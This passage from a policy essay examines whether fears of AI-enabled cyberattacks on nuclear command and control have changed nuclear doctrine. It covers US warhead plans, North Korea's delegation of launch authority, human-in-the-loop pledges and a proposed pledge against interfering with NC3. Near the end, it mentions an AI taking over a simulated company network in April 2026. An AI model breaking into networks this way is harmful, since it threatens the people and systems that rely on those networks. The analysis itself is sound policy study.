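Changes in American posture have more to do with the size of rival arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Congress has funded reopening missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and told the Pentagon to plan to put more warheads on Minuteman III missiles. Supporters of a larger force argue that the United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time. Opponents expect both countries to respond by building more weapons.

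Adding warheads to silo missiles would reduce stability. In 2022, the Department of Defense said it kept one warhead on each of these missiles partly to give an enemy less reason to strike first. If an attacker needed two warheads to destroy a silo, it would use two to eliminate one when the missile inside carried a single warhead, but the same two would eliminate three if the missile carried three, making a first strike more attractive. A silo missile with more warheads would also be a more tempting target for anyone who thought a cyberattack could delay its launch.

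The Pentagon is also reviewing its guidance to Strategic Command on planning for nuclear war. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads the command, said in August that the review would recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. Colby wants options that a president might choose in a regional war, instead of a threat to "blow up the world".

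NBC News also reported, according to an Arms Control Association summary, that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. Pimpale expects AI to make damage limitation more achievable, but if the report is correct, the government with the best AI may be relying less on damage limitation. Colby also came close to accepting that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other, saying that neither could "absolutely dominate". The evidence is still thin. Colby spoke only indirectly about strategic forces, and a congressional staffer told NBC that the study was out of line with President Trump's wishes.

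China's arsenal is growing quickly. The Department of Defense estimated in 2022 that China probably intended to have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by 2030. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military also describe work on an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which resembles launch on warning. A government might make such a change if it doubted that its command system would survive an attack. But Beijing hasn't publicly explained it that way, and China's worries about American missile defence and precise conventional weapons are much older than its worries about AI.

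North Korea is building more weapons too. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that it has 60 to 100 weapons and can produce material for another seven to 18 each year. At a steady rate, that would add 63 to 162 weapons by mid-2035. Kim had already declared a policy of "exponentially increasing" the arsenal. Han connects the growth with regional coercion and fighting a war on the Korean peninsula.

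No nuclear state has announced a move to launch on warning because of AI. In its 2022 review, the US Department of Defense instead wrote that it could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand a first strike. It also expected the president to have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios, partly because the United States has several kinds of warning sensor that can survive an attack. If AI made it much easier to corrupt the data from those sensors, that part of the argument would be weaker.

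### Delegation in North Korea

North Korea's new constitution is the best candidate for a change caused by fear of losing command and control. The country's parliament revised the text in March 2026, the South Korean government released a copy in May, and North Korea published the full version in November (Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organisation.

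Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) says this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in its nuclear command structure. In the previous constitution, that article gave Kim command of all the armed forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), from North Korea specialists at the Stimson Center, considers it highly probable that the constitutional article only publicises plans North Korea has had for years.

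38 North has the stronger argument about practice. The 2022 law already required a strike if the command system was in danger, which could hardly work if only Kim could order the strike, since he might be dead. The Institute for the Study of War is right that the wording is new, and publishing it serves to warn South Korea and the United States that killing Kim may not prevent retaliation.

In both analyses, the main cause is fear of a strike on the leadership. South Korea has openly planned for precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and leaders. The Institute for the Study of War suggests a second motive, the risk that units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with Pyongyang as North Korea spreads its weapons across more mobile launchers. Those units would need some authority to act without new orders, whether an earthquake, a bomb or a cyberattack had cut the link.

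North Korea is evidence for one part of the theory about AI, which is that a government afraid of losing contact with its forces may well delegate launch authority and say so. But North Korea mostly fears a missile strike on a command bunker. The threat of a cyberattack might strengthen the same fear, and even if Kim gave his reasons, the two threats could be hard to separate.

At the party congress in February 2026, Kim also called for developing AI, along with space technology, for national defence. This shows his interest in what AI could do for North Korea's armed forces, but it is little evidence of whether he fears an AI-enabled attack on his command system.

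### Money for resilience

Spending is the strongest sign that cyber threats have affected policy. The US has a $154 billion programme to sustain and modernise NC3, in large part because the equipment is old. But in 2022 the Department of Defense also promised to protect its nuclear forces against rivals' cyber and information capabilities.

No one can say how much of the money is due to cyber threats, because a single budget line may cover a new satellite that replaces an ageing one, resists jamming and uses better encryption. The effect of AI is even harder to isolate. Most of these programmes began well before AI could break into a company network, so AI can't be the reason they exist, although it may affect how engineers design them from now on.

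### Human control

AI has had a more visible effect on what governments promise about their own decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast from March 2026, two former US officials describe how this happened. In 2021, a US commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt recommended limits on the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested making the limits official policy. He recalls that Pentagon staff found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He thinks the limits got into the 2022 review partly because the staff had more important things to argue about.

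The resulting sentence promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. As Shanahan notes, the sentence in the three governments' joint paper to the United Nations doesn't mention AI, so a search for the term would miss it. He also points out that a US draft declaration on military AI contained similar nuclear language, but the published version didn't.

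These promises don't keep AI out of NC3. McGuire calls the idea that they do "profoundly wrong", and expects AI to be very useful for early warning and detection. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep the AI subordinate to human authority. A president could therefore make the final choice based on warnings that AI had sorted, and the United States would arguably have kept its promise as long as people were involved at each critical step.

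The statement Biden and Xi made in November 2024 is narrower. It covers control over the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House at the time, says he wouldn't call it an agreement, because the two governments just included the same sentence in separate accounts of a meeting. He still counts it as a success, because China rarely commits to anything on nuclear policy. Shanahan describes it as nonbinding.

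Later talks have produced even less in writing. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and China's account had only a general phrase about keeping AI under human control. Without a text, officials on the two sides could later disagree about what was promised.

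Russia's 2024 document has no equivalent sentence, but it reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president and calls for centralised command over them.

### A promise to leave NC3 alone

A pledge not to interfere with NC3 would restrict what a state does to a rival's forces, whereas human-control pledges restrict what it does with its own. Stefanovich's idea of a declaration by the five recognised nuclear states is the most modest version, and Romashkina's proposed ban on cyberattacks against military targets is more ambitious. No such pledge is in force between the nuclear powers.

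Negotiators would first have to decide whether the pledge covered spying. If it banned only disruption, intelligence agencies could keep breaking into command networks, and defenders would still have trouble telling a spy from a saboteur. A ban on all intrusions would be clearer, but each state would have to give up one way of finding out whether its rival was about to launch, and that information could also calm a crisis.

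They would also need to define NC3. A satellite that carries both nuclear orders and ordinary military traffic is a legitimate target in a conventional war, and generals would not want to exempt it. If each side listed its protected systems, it would reveal its most important targets to the other. It might also be tempted to list conventional equipment. A short list might be more realistic, perhaps only the missile-warning sensors and the links used only to carry launch orders.

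The usual objection is that nobody could verify such a pledge. States can use satellites to count missile silos, but not malicious programs. Inspectors would need access to a state's most secret networks, and they still wouldn't know what its hackers had stored elsewhere. A government could sign the pledge and keep its access to a rival's network, confident that nobody would prove it.

A potential victim can do some of the verification on its own network, without inspecting anything that belongs to the other side. A single intrusion may be hard to find, but a state that attempts many is much more likely to be caught. If a defender has a 5 percent chance of discovering each intrusion, it has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of 20.

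Discovering a break-in doesn't prove who was responsible, since a third party could have staged it. The victim might also have good evidence that it couldn't release without revealing its intelligence sources. In that case the pledge would probably give it grounds for little more than a private complaint.

A pledge to stay out of a rival's command and control systems could also make discovering an intruder more dangerous. A government that finds one today can dismiss it as routine spying, but after a pledge the same intruder would look more like preparation for an attack. The pledge might still be worthwhile if it made intrusions rare. If each intrusion had a 5 percent chance of being discovered, cutting the number from 20 to two would lower the chance of discovering at least one from 64 to about 10 percent. A discovery would then have to be more than six times as dangerous as before to cancel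 out the benefit.

States already make nuclear promises that nobody can check. The United States says it keeps its missiles aimed at the open ocean in normal times, so that an accidental launch would do less harm. China's no-first-use policy depends entirely on what its leaders would do in a crisis. Such promises can still give officials a reason to refuse a risky plan. A pledge on NC3 might do the same by requiring cyber commanders to get senior approval before operating near a rival's nuclear network.

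The political obstacle may be greater than the technical one. The United States has long been interested in stopping missiles before launch, especially North Korean ones, and a general ban would rule out one way of doing so. If Washington does reduce its emphasis on damage limitation, it would have less to lose from a pledge to Russia and China. It might still refuse to make the same promise to North Korea, the state whose law makes such a promise most necessary.

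### Which changes can be traced to AI?

The reasons on the public record are quite different from one change to the next.

| Change | Main reasons on the public record | Part played by cyber or AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States lists attacks on NC3 (2018) | Concern about non-nuclear strategic attacks | Cyber implied, AI absent |
| North Korea provides for an automatic strike (2022) and delegation (2026) | Fear of strikes on the leadership | Neither named |
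| Russia lowers its threshold for conventional attacks (2024) | War in Ukraine, weaker conventional forces | Neither named |
| United States plans for more warheads and limited options | Russian and Chinese forces, regional wars | Neither named |
| United States pays for more resilient NC3 | Old equipment, rivals' capabilities | Cyber named |
| Governments promise human control (2022 to 2024) | Concern about their own use of AI | AI is the reason, but not as a means of attack |

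No public change in doctrine or posture can yet be traced to AI-enabled disruption of NC3. That fits the view that little will change in the near term, but only weakly supports it, because governments have had little time to respond. An AI first took over a simulated company network in April 2026. Russia's last two doctrines were published four years apart, as were the last two US nuclear posture reviews, so even an alarmed government might need years to produce a new doctrine or review.

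The lack of published changes is only weak evidence that governments are not worried, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there was an even chance that a government had become seriously worried about AI and its NC3 this year, and that a worried government had a one in ten chance of changing its public doctrine within eight months. If it published no change, the chance that it was worried would fall only from 50 to about 47 percent.

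Secrecy makes the silence even less informative. The American review of employment guidance isn't meant for publication, and Colby said the government should be more careful about what it reveals in an era of great-power rivalry. He mentioned NSC 68, a Cold War strategy paper that shaped US policy for a generation before the public could read it. Pre-delegation is especially easy to hide, since a government can change it with a sealed order. Any change may therefore appear in the public texts last.

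It would still count against the claim if a government adopted launch on warning, or delegated launch authority earlier, and gave cyberattacks on its command system as the reason. China would be a particularly significant case because it has so far delegated late. A doctrine that named AI-enabled attacks on NC3 as grounds for nuclear use would also count against the claim, although a new clause alone might be little more than an update of the 2018 American list. More spending on backup links would not, since Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect threatened states to adapt in this way.

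An American decision to rely on launching under attack would be the hardest change to explain away. The Department of Defense has said publicly that it doesn't need to do so, because its forces can absorb a first strike and still respond. If it withdrew that statement and blamed the vulnerability of its command networks, it would be admitting that the breakthrough it warned about in 2018 had happened.
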